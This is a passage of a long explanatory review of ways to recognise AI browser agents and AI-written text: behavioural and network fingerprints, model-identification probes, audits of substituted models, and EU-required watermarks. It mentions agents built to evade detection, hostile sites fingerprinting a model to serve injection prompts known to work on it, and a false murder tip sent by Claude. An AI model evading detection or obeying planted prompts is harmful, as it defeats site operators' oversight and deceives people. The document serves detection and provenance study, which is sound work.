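| Visitor | How text gets into a field | Average gap between keys | Average time a key is held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Keystrokes | 120.4 ms | 97.5 ms |
| Manus | Keystrokes | 1.4 ms | 52.9 ms |
| Skyvern | Inserts longer text at once, except for the last 20 characters, which it types | 9.5 ms | 11.3 ms |
| Browser Use | Clears the field, then types | 5.3 ms | 10.2 ms |
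| Claude for Chrome | Normally fills the whole field at once | 0.6 ms when typing | 0.9 ms when typing |
| ChatGPT Agent | Pastes with Ctrl+V | None | 66.6 ms |
| Comet | Triggers a paste event, after Ctrl+A on Windows | None | 3.0 ms |
| Atlas | Triggers a paste event | None | None |

The students' timing also varied much more than any agent's, and they often pressed a key before releasing the previous one.

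Some of these habits come from the agents' code. Skyvern's code sets a gap of 10 ms between keys, close to the measured 9.5 ms. Browser Use's code sets a gap of 18 ms and a hold of 1 ms, but the page recorded a gap of 5.3 ms and a hold of 10.2 ms. Wang and colleagues think the browser queued the events and processed them in bursts. If so, the fingerprint depends partly on the browser's speed, and the same agent might look different on a slower computer.

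A user's instructions can also change the fingerprint. In the forum task, the researchers told every agent to type its reply rather than paste it. Only Claude for Chrome switched to typing in response, but it typed far faster than a person could.

ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but still pasted with Ctrl+V, where a Mac user would press Cmd+V. A site could check for this mismatch with a simple rule instead of a classifier.

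The agents scrolled in two main ways. Skyvern and Manus often jumped instantly to the element they needed, which suggests that they had information about the page's structure. Atlas, Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent moved down in several steps, as an agent would if it had to examine a new screenshot each time. Browser Use seemed to do both. The students generally scrolled for longer and covered more distance than the agents, although ChatGPT Agent exceeded them on both measures.

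Pointer movement separated the students from the agents most clearly. All seven agents produced a single movement event at the click location, immediately before the click. The students produced a continuous path, from which the researchers could calculate features such as curvature.

### Browser fingerprints and the machines behind them

The browser features did worse largely because they described the computer an agent was running on. On the researchers' MacBook, Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome all used Chromium-based browsers and produced the same browser fingerprint. Atlas ran only on the Mac, while the other two also ran on other computers. The shared fingerprint therefore came most often from Atlas, so the classifier labelled every visit with that fingerprint as Atlas.

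The two cloud agents were easier to identify because they ran on unusual machines. ChatGPT Agent reported 13 processor cores and only one font, Calibri, while Manus reported no fonts. Skyvern ran locally but replaced some of the computer's properties with its own, including a New York time zone.

Even 0.82 may be too high an estimate for ordinary use. No student shared a fingerprint with an agent, but the agents ran on the laboratory's machines while the students used their own. Wang and colleagues warn that people and agents could share fingerprints in practice. A local agent such as Claude for Chrome runs in its user's browser, so it might have exactly the same fingerprint as the user.

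Each student also repeated the tasks. If the researchers divided the recordings at random, most students' computers would have appeared in both the training and the test data, and a classifier could have learned to recognise those particular computers as human. This may partly explain the perfect combined score.

Fayolle, Bouhenniche and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had more success without behavioural features. They sent six agents to test sites and could tell all six from people and from one another. Besides the browser's reported properties, they used network addresses, request headers and TLS fingerprints, which describe how a visitor's software opens an encrypted connection.

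Their agents also used more varied browsers. Skyvern ran in Microsoft Edge and ChatGPT Agent in an older version of Chromium, and each had a TLS fingerprint that no other visitor shared. But the human visits came from Chrome and Firefox on two laptops, so the experiment couldn't show whether Skyvern differed from a person using Edge. Claude for Chrome ran in the same version of Chrome as the human visits and had the same TLS fingerprints, so only its headers or browser properties could have distinguished it from them.

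### New tasks and short visits

A site's owner can't collect training data for everything an agent might do there. To see how much this matters, Wang and colleagues trained their classifiers on two of the tasks and tested them on the third:

| Task left out of training | F1 from behaviour | F1 from behaviour and browser features |
|---|---|---|
| Forum | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |
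| Shopping | 0.74 | 0.97 |

The behavioural classifier had partly learned what each agent did in a particular task. For example, Skyvern types at most 20 characters of any text, so it makes many keystrokes in a form with many short fields but hardly any in a long forum post. A classifier trained only on forms would learn a pattern that doesn't match Skyvern's behaviour on a forum.

Adding browser features mostly solved the problem in this experiment, because those features don't depend on the task. But the agents ran on the same computers in training and testing, so browser features would probably help less with an agent on an unfamiliar computer.

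The behavioural classifier also needed about three minutes to reach its best performance, and the combined classifier needed about one. Most agents finished their tasks within three minutes, so a site that relied on behaviour alone would often get its most reliable result as the visitor was leaving. That might be early enough to stop a purchase but too late to stop an agent from reading an article.

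### Cloudflare's free tools

Wang and colleagues also turned on two of Cloudflare's free tools for blocking AI bots and had the seven agents repeat the tasks. Cloudflare fully blocked only Manus, which was in its directory of verified bots and so had probably identified itself. The other six agents completed their tasks, although Cloudflare blocked some requests from the companies behind Claude, Comet and ChatGPT Agent. For Claude and Comet, these requests came from the companies' servers, not from the agent in the user's browser.

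The researchers contrast this with their own classifier, which detected all seven. The comparison is not quite fair, because the classifier had been trained on hundreds of visits by the same agents to the same website. Cloudflare's tools had not been trained on those visits, and they have to avoid blocking real customers on millions of different sites. The test covered only the free tools, but it does show that a small site's owner could turn on a setting called "Block AI Bots" and still receive visits from most of these agents.

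Fayolle and colleagues found something similar with a slightly different set of free Cloudflare tools, which let through the agents Claude for Chrome, ChatGPT Agent, Skyvern and OpenClaw. The tools also let through cURL, a basic download program that names itself in every request. The researchers concluded that one of the tools acted only on traffic from known data centres, and their cURL requests came from a university.

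The same tools let Browser Use through in its normal mode but blocked it in "stealth" mode, which sent the traffic from addresses that Cloudflare already distrusted. The free tools in both studies therefore seem to have relied heavily on labels of origin.

### Agents that look alike on the network

Kang and colleagues combined network and behavioural evidence in a framework called MARK. They ran six agents 30 times each: AutoGen, Browser Use, Skyvern, and agents based on Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They also recorded 30 people and ran three traditional crawlers, programs that download pages without clicking or typing.

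The agents and people visited seven pages designed to reveal differences in how they use a website. One page had a button that appeared only when the pointer was over a panel. Another had a quiz in which the answer buttons' hidden names contradicted their visible text, to test which an agent would follow.

The researchers trained a separate classifier on each kind of evidence. These are the F1 scores:

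| Visitor | Timing of requests | TLS and connection settings | Request headers | Behaviour on the page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Browser Use | 0.75 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Skyvern | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Claude | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Gemini | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| People | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
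| Published average | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 1.00 |

The first three averages include the crawlers, which were very easy to recognise. Without them, the averages fall to 0.79 for timing, 0.64 for TLS and connection settings, and 0.70 for headers. The crawlers don't run a page's scripts, so they produced no behavioural data. Combining all four kinds of evidence also gave a score of 1.0 for agents and people.

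Browser Use stood out because 89% of its requests contained combinations of headers that a real browser wouldn't send. For example, a browser can label a request as one that the user started directly, without a link from any site. That label makes no sense on a request for an image embedded in a page.

Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT, by contrast, looked almost identical on the network. All three used a version of Chrome that runs without a visible window, listed the same encryption methods in the same order, and left out the header that states the user's preferred language. The classifiers that used only TLS or only headers identified no Gemini visits correctly.

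Kang and colleagues suggest that the three agents may share infrastructure or software. This is plausible because a network fingerprint describes the browser and machine making the connection, regardless of which model chooses the actions. For example, the order in which Chromium lists encryption methods depends on whether the machine has hardware support for one of them. Developers who use a model through a computer-use interface often supply the browser themselves, so the similarity might come from the researchers' set-up.

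The models still differed in how they used the browser. ChatGPT sent requests in short bursts separated by long pauses, and seven of its 30 runs took about 700 seconds. Claude was fast and consistent, while Gemini was slow but steady. Request timing alone distinguished the three quite well, and pointer and keyboard activity distinguished them completely.

The perfect behavioural score depends partly on the test site. Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Skyvern skipped the last page in all 30 runs, while the instructions for the human participants covered all seven pages. Of the agents, only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked the button that appeared on hovering. The classifier's features included which pages a visitor had opened and which tasks it had completed, so it could use these differences directly, but they might not exist on an ordinary website.

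Similar caution applies to the network scores for people. To protect their privacy, all 30 participants used the researchers' laptop, so the network classifiers may have learned to recognise that laptop. When the researchers removed the features most specific to one machine, the F1 for people fell from 0.97 to 0.84 with TLS features but hardly changed with headers.

MARK can tentatively classify a visitor early on. After three requests, the combined classifier had an F1 of just over 0.60, mostly from TLS and header features. The behavioural features became more useful later. Kang and colleagues suggest that a site could gain time by putting an unimportant page in front of its valuable content. They didn't test the classifier on later versions of the agents, or against an operator trying to avoid detection.

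### Different behaviour under the same name

The two studies disagree about how agents move the pointer. Wang and colleagues found that it jumped directly to each target, while Kang and colleagues report that Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT moved it more than 150 pixels between clicks on some pages.

These findings may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured the total distance the pointer travelled, which is the same whether it jumps 150 pixels in one step or glides there in a straight line. Wang and colleagues looked for pointer events between clicks and found none. Distance alone doesn't show whether the agents in the later study moved the pointer smoothly.

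The two studies also tested different software. Wang and colleagues tested Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, while Kang and colleagues used a Claude model through Anthropic's computer-use tool for developers. The extension normally filled a text field all at once, but the agent built on the developer tool typed one character at a time. ChatGPT's agent pasted text in one study and typed it in the other.

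Skyvern's typing also differed between studies. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, it typed up to 20 characters of each text, while Kang and colleagues found that it entered text without any keystrokes. They don't compare versions, but an update or a different setting could explain the difference.

A classifier trained on one team's recordings might therefore fail to recognise an agent of the same name in the other team's recordings. In practice, the classifier identifies a particular version of a harness with a particular model, browser and set of instructions. Commercial agents can also change without notice. Wang and colleagues saw ChatGPT Agent's browser fingerprint change several times during their experiment, although the other commercial agents stayed mostly stable.

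### Identifying the model

In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the model inside the agent. They connected 14 models to the same harness and gave them research tasks on Wikipedia and shopping tasks on Amazon. Only the model changed, so any consistent difference in behaviour had to come from the model or the service running it.

The classifier reached an F1 of 96% on one set of questions for the model it recognised best, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite. Its average F1 across all models and tasks was 75%, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The most useful features concerned timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied.

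Choudhary and colleagues found that detection didn't require an agent's thinking pauses, which seems to conflict with this result. But they were separating agents from people, and the automation library's behaviour was enough to tell the two apart. When every visitor uses the same library, the pauses are one of the main differences left between them.

Identification still depends heavily on the harness. When Lugoloobi and colleagues trained their classifier on one harness and tested it on another, its performance fell almost to chance. Training on both brought it back to between 0.74 and 0.81. A site could therefore identify a model only if it had examples of that model in the same harness.

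It would also need a fairly long visit. Average F1 was 0.27 after 10 recorded events, 0.56 after 50 and 0.72 after 100. An agent that opens one page and reads it may not produce enough events to identify its model.

A website might use this information to block certain models. Lugoloobi and colleagues are more concerned that hostile sites could identify a visiting model and then show it hidden instructions already known to work against it.

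### Identifying agents from encrypted traffic

An observer can recognise some agents without access to the page. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) considers an observer, such as the operator of a Wi-Fi network, who can't read the encrypted messages between a user and an AI service but can see when data passes and how much.

The agents in this study were specialised assistants for jobs such as searching the scientific literature or writing code. Their work produces recognisable patterns in network traffic. An assistant that generates an image, for instance, sends some text, pauses, and then sends a large burst of data. The researchers' system, AgentPrint, counts packets and measures the volume of data in short intervals, then passes the results to a neural network. AgentPrint identified 50 agents with an F1 of 0.866.

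Zhang and colleagues then tried to guess each person's occupation from the set of agents that person had used. They divided occupations into 12 groups and counted a guess as successful if the right group was among the top three. For 49 real participants, the guesses succeeded 69.1% of the time, compared with 25% for random guesses.

A website can't use AgentPrint to identify its visitors, because the traffic it analyses runs between the user and the AI company, not through the site. But the study supports the finding that an agent's pace and sequence of actions can identify it even when an observer knows nothing about the content. Here, identification exposes the agent's user, who may not want to hide from websites but may still expect encryption to keep their use of a medical assistant private.

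### Agents missing from the training data

FP-Agent's final classifier has eight possible labels: the seven agents and "human". If Meta's Muse visited the site, the classifier would give it one of those eight labels, all of them wrong. The closed-world limit is that a classifier trained on a fixed list of products can't identify any other product, however well it performs on the listed ones.

If a site only wants to separate people from agents, mistaking Muse for Browser Use might do no harm, but mistaking it for a person would defeat the purpose. Wang and colleagues hope that the large differences between people and agents will extend to new products, which is reasonable for products that use similar automation libraries. They could have tested this by training on six agents and checking whether the classifier mistook the seventh for a person, but they don't report such a test, and neither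 do Kang and colleagues.

Choudhary and colleagues trained four detectors to distinguish people from simulated bots, then tested them on real agent sessions. Three of the detectors classified 39.1%, 34.5% and 30.0% of the agent sessions as human, and the fourth labelled every session a bot. When the researchers added agents to the training data as a third category, detectors of three types recognised them all.

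The researchers blame the old detectors' failure on having only two categories, but they acknowledge that such a detector would also catch agents if its training data included agents labelled as bots. The lack of examples seems to have mattered more than the lack of an "agent" category, so even a detector with that category might miss agents that work differently from those in its training data. The researchers expect detectors to miss agents that send input through the operating system instead of an automation library.

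A classifier can be allowed to answer "unknown". Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this by leaving one model at a time out of the training data and measuring how well the classifier separated its visits from those of the models it knew, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most models scored above 0.60, and the best result was 0.84, for GPT-5.4. Seed-2.0-Lite was the easiest model to identify when the classifier had trained on it, but when it was left out, it scored only 0.38 on one shopping task. The classifier tended to mistake it for a model it knew, so a high score on listed models doesn't show how well a classifier will detect an unlisted one.

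AgentPrint did better when its test included unfamiliar agents, with a median F1 that stayed above 0.80 for the 50 known agents. That score measures whether unfamiliar agents cause errors in recognising the known ones, and doesn't involve identifying the unfamiliar agents.

Adding a new product to a classifier is quick once there are recordings of it. Lugoloobi and colleagues could retrain their classifier in seconds. Getting the recordings takes longer, because somebody has to notice the product, gain access to it and run it many times on suitable tasks. They then have to repeat some of this work when its maker changes the software.

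## Recognising AI systems from the text they produce

Text can help identify an AI system even when nobody can observe its mouse movements or keystrokes. A company that pays for access to a model can check from its answers which model it is getting. A teacher or editor may want to know whether an essay came from an AI at all, which is harder because somebody may have edited the text.

### Asking questions to identify a model

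Many people use a model through another company's chatbot, app or programming interface (API), and rely on that company to tell them which model it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes how a provider could cut its costs by covertly running a different model from the one it advertises and bills for. Asking the model for its name doesn't reliably identify it, because the provider can tell it what to answer in a system prompt, a set of instructions hidden from the user. The name is a provenance label that is as easy to copy as a user-agent string.

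In *LLMmap*, Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese (2024) identified models from their answers to carefully chosen questions. *Invisible Traces* (2025) explains that a useful question has to produce different answers from different models but similar answers from the same model under different settings. "What is the capital of France?" is a poor choice because nearly every model gives the same answer. A request for a story is risky because one model may write a different story each time.

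LLMmap distinguished 42 model versions with over 95% accuracy, using as few as eight questions. The researchers designed it to work despite unknown system prompts, different randomness settings, and software that adds retrieved documents to the user's question. They doubted that a service could defend itself well against identification by a resourceful questioner. A tracker's operator can easily change its address, but a service that disguises its model's answers may also make them worse.

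Ordinary answers can also identify a model. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers gave several models the same prompts and trained a classifier on the resulting texts. The classifier identified whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. For chatbots, the first few words were enough to do better than chance.

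Randomly shuffling the words in each answer hardly lowered the classifier's accuracy, so much of a model's style lies in which words it uses, not their order. In this respect, the classifier is closer to behavioural fingerprinting than to exact signature matching.

### Comparing a service with a trusted copy

*Model Equality Testing* (2024) describes a way for a customer to check whether a service runs the model it claims to. The customer compares two sets of answers to the same prompts, one from the service and one from a trusted copy of the model. Because the customer already knows which model the service claims to run, there is no need to search a list of candidates.

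A single model gives varied answers, so the test has to allow for this. It counts how many characters or tokens (words or pieces of words) differ between pairs of answers. If both sets come from the same model, answers from different sets should differ about as much as answers within a set. To find out how large a gap between these two amounts chance alone could produce, the researchers repeatedly shuffle the answers between the two sets and recalculate the gap. They reject the service's claim if the original gap is larger than nearly all the shuffled ones.

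The test detected the median kind of alteration 77.4% of the time, using an average of ten answers per prompt. The researchers also tried it on commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Of 31 combinations of service and model, 11 produced answers that did not match those from the weights Meta had released. These mismatches don't prove that anyone was cheating, since a software error or an undisclosed technical change can also alter a model's answers.

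Another method, the Rank-based Uniformity Test, needs only one answer per prompt from the service but typically 100 from the trusted copy. *DiFR* (2025) explains that the auditor uses the copy's word probabilities to rank the service's answer. If the two models are the same, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly. The auditor therefore needs to run the model locally, which rules out most closed models.

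*DiFR* also proposes a stricter check that requires the provider's cooperation. If the provider and the auditor use the same random seed (the number that determines a model's random choices), they should get nearly the same words and can compare them one by one. Like a signed web request, this lets an honest provider prove more than an outsider could establish alone.

### System prompts, fine-tuning and mixed models

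A hidden system prompt affects these methods differently. LLMmap picks the closest known model, so it can tolerate some changes in the answers. An equality test checks for any difference, so a system prompt that shortens the answers could make it reject the right model. The methods can also give different results after fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on further examples. A classifier might correctly name the original model, while an equality test should report that the service is running something else. Either result could be useful, depending on whether the customer cares about the model's origin or its exact behaviour.

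A router can also send some requests to the promised model and others to a cheaper one. An example based on the method in *AgentProv* (2026) shows why this is hard to detect. The researchers identify the model inside an agent by presenting it with fixed situations and recording which tools it chooses. Suppose that in one situation the promised model searches the web 80% of the time and opens a file 20% of the time, while the cheaper model does each half the time. The test adds up the squared differences:

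0.3² + 0.3² = 0.18

If the router sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the web search rate falls from 80% to 77%, and the sum of the squared differences is 0.03² + 0.03², or 0.0018. The auditor would need roughly a hundred times as many samples to detect this as to detect full substitution. But an auditor who knows how both models behave can also estimate the share of requests sent to the cheaper one, since 77% is a tenth of the way from 80% to the cheaper model's 50%.

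*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) tests this kind of estimate on relays, services that pass requests to other companies' models. The experiments cover 16 models from 10 families, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek, with substitutions both within and between families. The researchers also test relays that override the customer's settings. They count a rejection as a false alarm only if the relay runs the claimed model in the reference configuration, so an auditor still has to work out whether a failed test means the wrong model or just different settings.

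*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* considers providers that try to get a substituted model past an audit. They may run a compressed version of the promised model, mix models at random, or recognise test questions and send only those to the genuine model. The researchers found that tests using only the text were weak against subtle substitutions. The probabilities that a model assigned to each word were better evidence, but many services don't disclose them. Auditors can make test questions harder to recognise by making them resemble ordinary customers' requests, though such questions may reveal less about the model.

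### The EU's duty to mark AI output

A teacher who suspects that an AI system wrote an essay can look for a mark that an AI company deliberately put in the text, or judge the style, but can't send more questions to the system that may have written it.

Several large AI companies introduced text marks in 2026 to comply with EU law. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output so that software can detect it as artificial. The rules began to apply on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Systems already on the market had until December 2 to meet the marking requirement, according to Cooley's *EU AI Act* (2026), and that deadline has now passed. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover,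 with lower limits for smaller companies.

People who use AI to publish deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, have a separate duty to tell the audience that they used AI. This duty doesn't apply to text if a person has substantially reviewed it and taken editorial responsibility for it. Stan (2026) points out in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks* that a newspaper can therefore publish an article written entirely by AI without a visible label. The marking duty has its own exception for standard editing, such as correcting grammar.

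A voluntary code of practice gives companies one way to meet the marking duty. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that the code's drafters discussed a minimum text length with major providers and set it at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, because they thought watermarking would harm quality only in very short texts. This minimum leaves out many emails, product reviews and forum posts.

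### Content credentials and watermarks

Companies can attach a content credential to images and other files, in a format known as C2PA. The credential is a small, cryptographically signed note in the file's metadata, the information stored alongside its visible content. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the company's credential records that Claude made or processed the file but doesn't identify the user. Anyone can check it with a compatible tool. Like a signature under Web Bot Auth, the credential is hard to forge but easy to leave out. A screenshot, for example, copies the picture without the note.

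Copied text has no metadata to record its origin, so companies put a watermark in the choice of words. A language model often has several suitable next words and picks one at random. In Anthropic's example, "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermarking system makes that random choice using a secret key and the preceding few words. The sentence looks ordinary to a reader, but someone with the key can check whether the word choices match the key.

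A watermark is a provenance label in that it connects a text with the holder of a key. But a detector finds the watermark in the text itself, so it survives when somebody copies the text to another website, unlike a label based on an address.

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri, See and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind and described in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (2024). OpenAI announced its own method, textGrain, in October 2026. In an interview in Fan (2026), *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, Li Xiang, one of textGrain's inventors, illustrates it with a model that is equally likely to write "warm" or "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The two words remain equally likely on average across keys, but each key leaves a pattern. According to the interview, OpenAI limits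 how much the watermark can reduce the model's freedom of choice, since a stronger mark can make repeated answers less varied.

### Testing a watermark

*Keyrings and TextOrca*, from the French AI company Mistral, explains detection with coin tosses. If a secret key determines a sequence of heads and tails, anyone with the key can reproduce it. A fair coin would match a particular sequence of 12 results by chance once in 4,096 attempts on average.

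Text is less clear-cut because the key only influences the model's choices. In a simplified version of SynthID-Text, the model draws two candidate words at each position using its normal probabilities. The key and the four preceding words determine a score of 0 or 1 for every possible word, as if by coin toss. The system writes the candidate with the higher score and breaks ties at random.

Text from any other source scores 1 at about half of its positions. If the two candidates differ 40% of the time, watermarked text scores 1 at about 60%. A detector with the key recalculates the scores, counts the ones and works out how likely that count would be without a watermark:

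| Passage | Typical number of ones | Chance of at least that many without a watermark |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 120 | 0.3% |
| 50 words, unedited | 30 | 10% |
| 200 words, with a tenth replaced | 112 | 5% |
| 200 words, with a quarter replaced | 105 | 26% |

A detector set to a 1% false-alarm rate would flag only the first passage. The 50-word passage has the same proportion of ones, but chance could easily produce that proportion in so few words. Editing greatly weakens detection because each replaced word also changes the scores of the next four. After someone replaces a quarter of the words throughout a passage, fewer than a quarter of the positions still have both their original word and the four original words before it.

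OpenAI's results show a similar decline. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that textGrain's detector, with a target of 1% false alarms, found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. In a test of edited 400-token passages, the detection rate fell from 92% to 66% when synonyms replaced a tenth of the words, and to 17% when they replaced a quarter.

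Mistral's newer method detected 91–95% of 256-token passages with a stricter target of 0.1% false alarms. In Mistral's own comparison, it performed better than SynthID-Text or textGrain with a similar loss of variety. Rates from different companies' tests aren't directly comparable, because they depend on the subject and on how much choice the model has. OpenAI found detection substantially harder in mathematics. After "2 + 2 =", a model has only one sensible choice, so that choice can't be watermarked. Computer code often has the same problem.

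### Missing marks

A text may have no detectable mark because its maker never added one. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists watermarking for the company's newer models and many older ones, but six of the older models may not mark text reliably if a developer changes certain randomness settings. OpenAI watermarks text by default only for ChatGPT and Codex users in the EU, though API customers anywhere can turn the watermark on. Someone who runs an openly available model on their own computer can use software that adds no watermark.

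The false murder tip in Philadelphia would probably have escaped detection too. Claude sent it in July 2026, before the marking duty applied, and a few lines in a web form would have been too short to test reliably anyway.

Other marks disappear after the content is produced. Converting or re-saving a file can remove its content credential. OpenAI warns on a help page that cropping or compression can damage an image's watermark. Paraphrasing, translating, or mixing a text with other writing can damage its watermark too. A missing mark, like a missing signature on a web request, is therefore weak evidence that a person was responsible.

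Most people can't check for text watermarks themselves. OpenAI restricts its detector to approved researchers and expert organisations, partly because of the risk of mistakes. Anthropic offers access to eligible groups such as regulators, journalists and educational organisations, and to some businesses. Each detector also checks only for its own company's key, so a negative result from Anthropic's detector doesn't rule out ChatGPT as the source.

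### Detectors that judge style

Style detectors don't need a watermark key or the AI company's cooperation. They learn from examples of human and AI writing, including how often each uses particular words and sentence patterns. Anthropic mentions that AI models seem to overuse "quietly" and the pattern "this isn't X, it's Y".

The best of these detectors had become very accurate by 2025. In tests on a large collection of texts of different kinds and lengths, the commercial products Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero did better than an open-source detector based on the language model RoBERTa. Pangram wrongly flagged almost no human writing and missed almost no AI writing. It stayed accurate on passages of 50 words or fewer and on text that "humanizer" tools had rewritten to seem less artificial. Published watermark results for short or edited text are worse.

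Those error rates apply to writing like the samples in the test. Brinsa (2026), in *Moby-Dick Failed the AI Test or the Test Failed Moby-Dick*, divided Herman Melville's 1851 novel into blocks and ran them through Pangram, which attributed 44% of the book to AI. This was one consultant's informal test of an unusual book, so we can infer little from it about how Pangram would treat a modern student essay. But it shows that a detector with excellent average results can go badly wrong on unfamiliar material.

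Watermark detection has an advantage over style detection because its designer can calculate the false alarm rate in advance. Text written by someone without the key should score like a series of coin tosses, whoever the writer is. A style detector's false alarm rate has to be estimated from examples, which may not include anyone who writes like the person under suspicion.

That matters for people writing in a second language, who may use different vocabulary and phrasing from the human writers in the training data. Watermark detection shouldn't flag English they wrote themselves as AI writing, but watermarks can still affect them more than others. Someone who drafts a letter in Polish and has Claude translate it will get a fully watermarked letter, because Claude chose every English word. The watermark is correct, but a reader may wrongly conclude that the ideas also came from Claude. BTW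 Media reports that OpenAI had earlier hesitated to watermark text partly because it might discourage non-native English speakers from using AI as a writing tool.

### Paraphrase and mixed authorship

Paraphrasing is the closest equivalent to obfuscating a script, because both change the form and keep what matters to the person making the change. A text watermark is more fragile than a behavioural signature because it consists of the word choices that a paraphrase replaces.

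In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, a classifier could still identify the original model after another model had rewritten, translated or summarised its text. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) cites similar findings from research on authorship. Some of the habits that identify a model must therefore lie in what it mentions or how it organises an answer.

A rewritten tracker still tracks people, so the user's objection remains. It is less clear whether a detector should still flag AI-generated text that someone has thoroughly rewritten. Anthropic suggests that if someone replaces every word, it is arguable whether the text is still AI-generated. A teacher who wanted the student to develop the argument might still consider it AI-generated, while an editor checking facts may not care who chose the words.

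Documents that combine human and AI writing resemble bundled scripts. Suppose a student writes 300 words of an essay and adds 100 watermarked words. In the simplified test above, the whole essay would typically score 210 ones out of 400, and ordinary writing would score at least that many about 17% of the time. The 100 watermarked words alone would score about 60, which ordinary writing of that length would reach only about 3% of the time.

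Testing smaller pieces therefore helps, much as judging single functions helps with a bundled script. But the teacher doesn't know where the AI passage begins, and each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm. If the teacher tests four separate 100-word passages, each with a 3% risk of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 11%. Very small pieces contain too few word choices to test, much like the short signatures Chen and colleagues had to discard.

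Light editing by an AI is an awkward case. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press officers' own drafts could end up with an AI mark even if they used Claude only to clean them up. Stan made the same criticism, noting that EU law exempts grammar correction. Anthropic replied that the watermark applies only to words Claude chooses, so a few corrections would often leave too little of it to detect. That should protect someone who asks for a spelling check, but it might not protect someone who asks Claude to "improve" a paragraph and gets half of it replaced.

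Li says that a watermark can't show what proportion of a text came from AI, and Anthropic acknowledges that its own watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. A school that allows AI editing but forbids AI drafting would need other evidence, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the student.

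## Whether the lesson from content blocking holds for AI agents

Chen and colleagues put their case against address lists in one line: "URLs are cheap to change, script behavior is more difficult to change". A website that tries to recognise AI agents by how they type and click relies on the same reasoning, which has five premises:

1. An operator can change a program's origin cheaply.
2. Changing the behaviour that the detector matches is expensive.
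3. The detector can observe that behaviour.
4. Somebody has labelled examples to compare it with.
5. A match is a good enough reason for the response, such as blocking.

All five held reasonably well for the tracking scripts in the 2019 crawl. For AI agents, the most serious doubts are about how hard it is to change behaviour and what a match justifies.

### The cost of changing origin

An agent's operator can send a different user-agent string or rent a machine with a different network address, just as a tracker's operator can copy a script to a new address. When Castle tested four agents, only OpenAI's identified itself. Two of the others, Browserbase and Skyvern, advertised their ability to go unnoticed.

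Some agents will say what they are if a site asks. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) tested browser agents on online surveys, and the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people. The paper recommends asking about AI use directly, as well as tracking keystrokes.

Signatures don't solve this problem for a public site. People don't sign their web requests, so the site has to let in unsigned visitors, which can include undeclared agents.

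### Purpose and by-products

A tracking script has to store or send information about the visitor. Its author can rename, move or encrypt it, but a version that collected nothing would be useless to the company paying for it.

Even with scripts, this makes only part of a signature costly to change, since one harmless extra line is enough to alter the hash.

An agent that books a flight also has to take certain actions, such as entering a name and a date and submitting the form. But a person has to do the same, so those actions don't distinguish agents from people. Classifiers rely instead on details such as the gap between keystrokes, which are by-products of the software that operates the browser and make no difference to the booking.

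A developer might remove such a by-product without thinking about detection. Wang and colleagues found that, on the flight form, Browser Use triggered about twice as many "change" events as the other agents. These events signal that a field has a new value, and Browser Use's code clears each field before filling it. A developer tidying that code could delete the extra step, which would remove one of the classifier's best clues to Browser Use.

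Castle's tests add to the disagreements between published descriptions of the same product. In these tests, Comet clicked without producing any pointer movement events, while Wang and colleagues recorded one before each click. Skyvern appeared as Microsoft Edge, as it did to Fayolle and colleagues, but Kang and colleagues saw it as Chrome. None of these teams trained a classifier on one version of an agent and tested it on the next, so we know that fingerprints vary but not how quickly a classifier would become unreliable.

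Some by-products are harder to remove. *Turing Test on Screen* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compared people and AI agents using 21 phone apps. One agent typically waited 5 to 10 seconds between actions and another 50 to 80, because their models needed time to decide what to do. When the researchers disguised these pauses along with the agents' swipes and taps, the agents completed fewer tasks in four of the five groups of apps. In trip planning, their success rate fell from 75% to 15%. In video streaming, it rose from 61% to 75%, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

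Customers don't like waiting, so developers may eliminate long pauses by making their models faster. That would weaken this signal even if they had no interest in hiding their agents.

### Agents that imitate people

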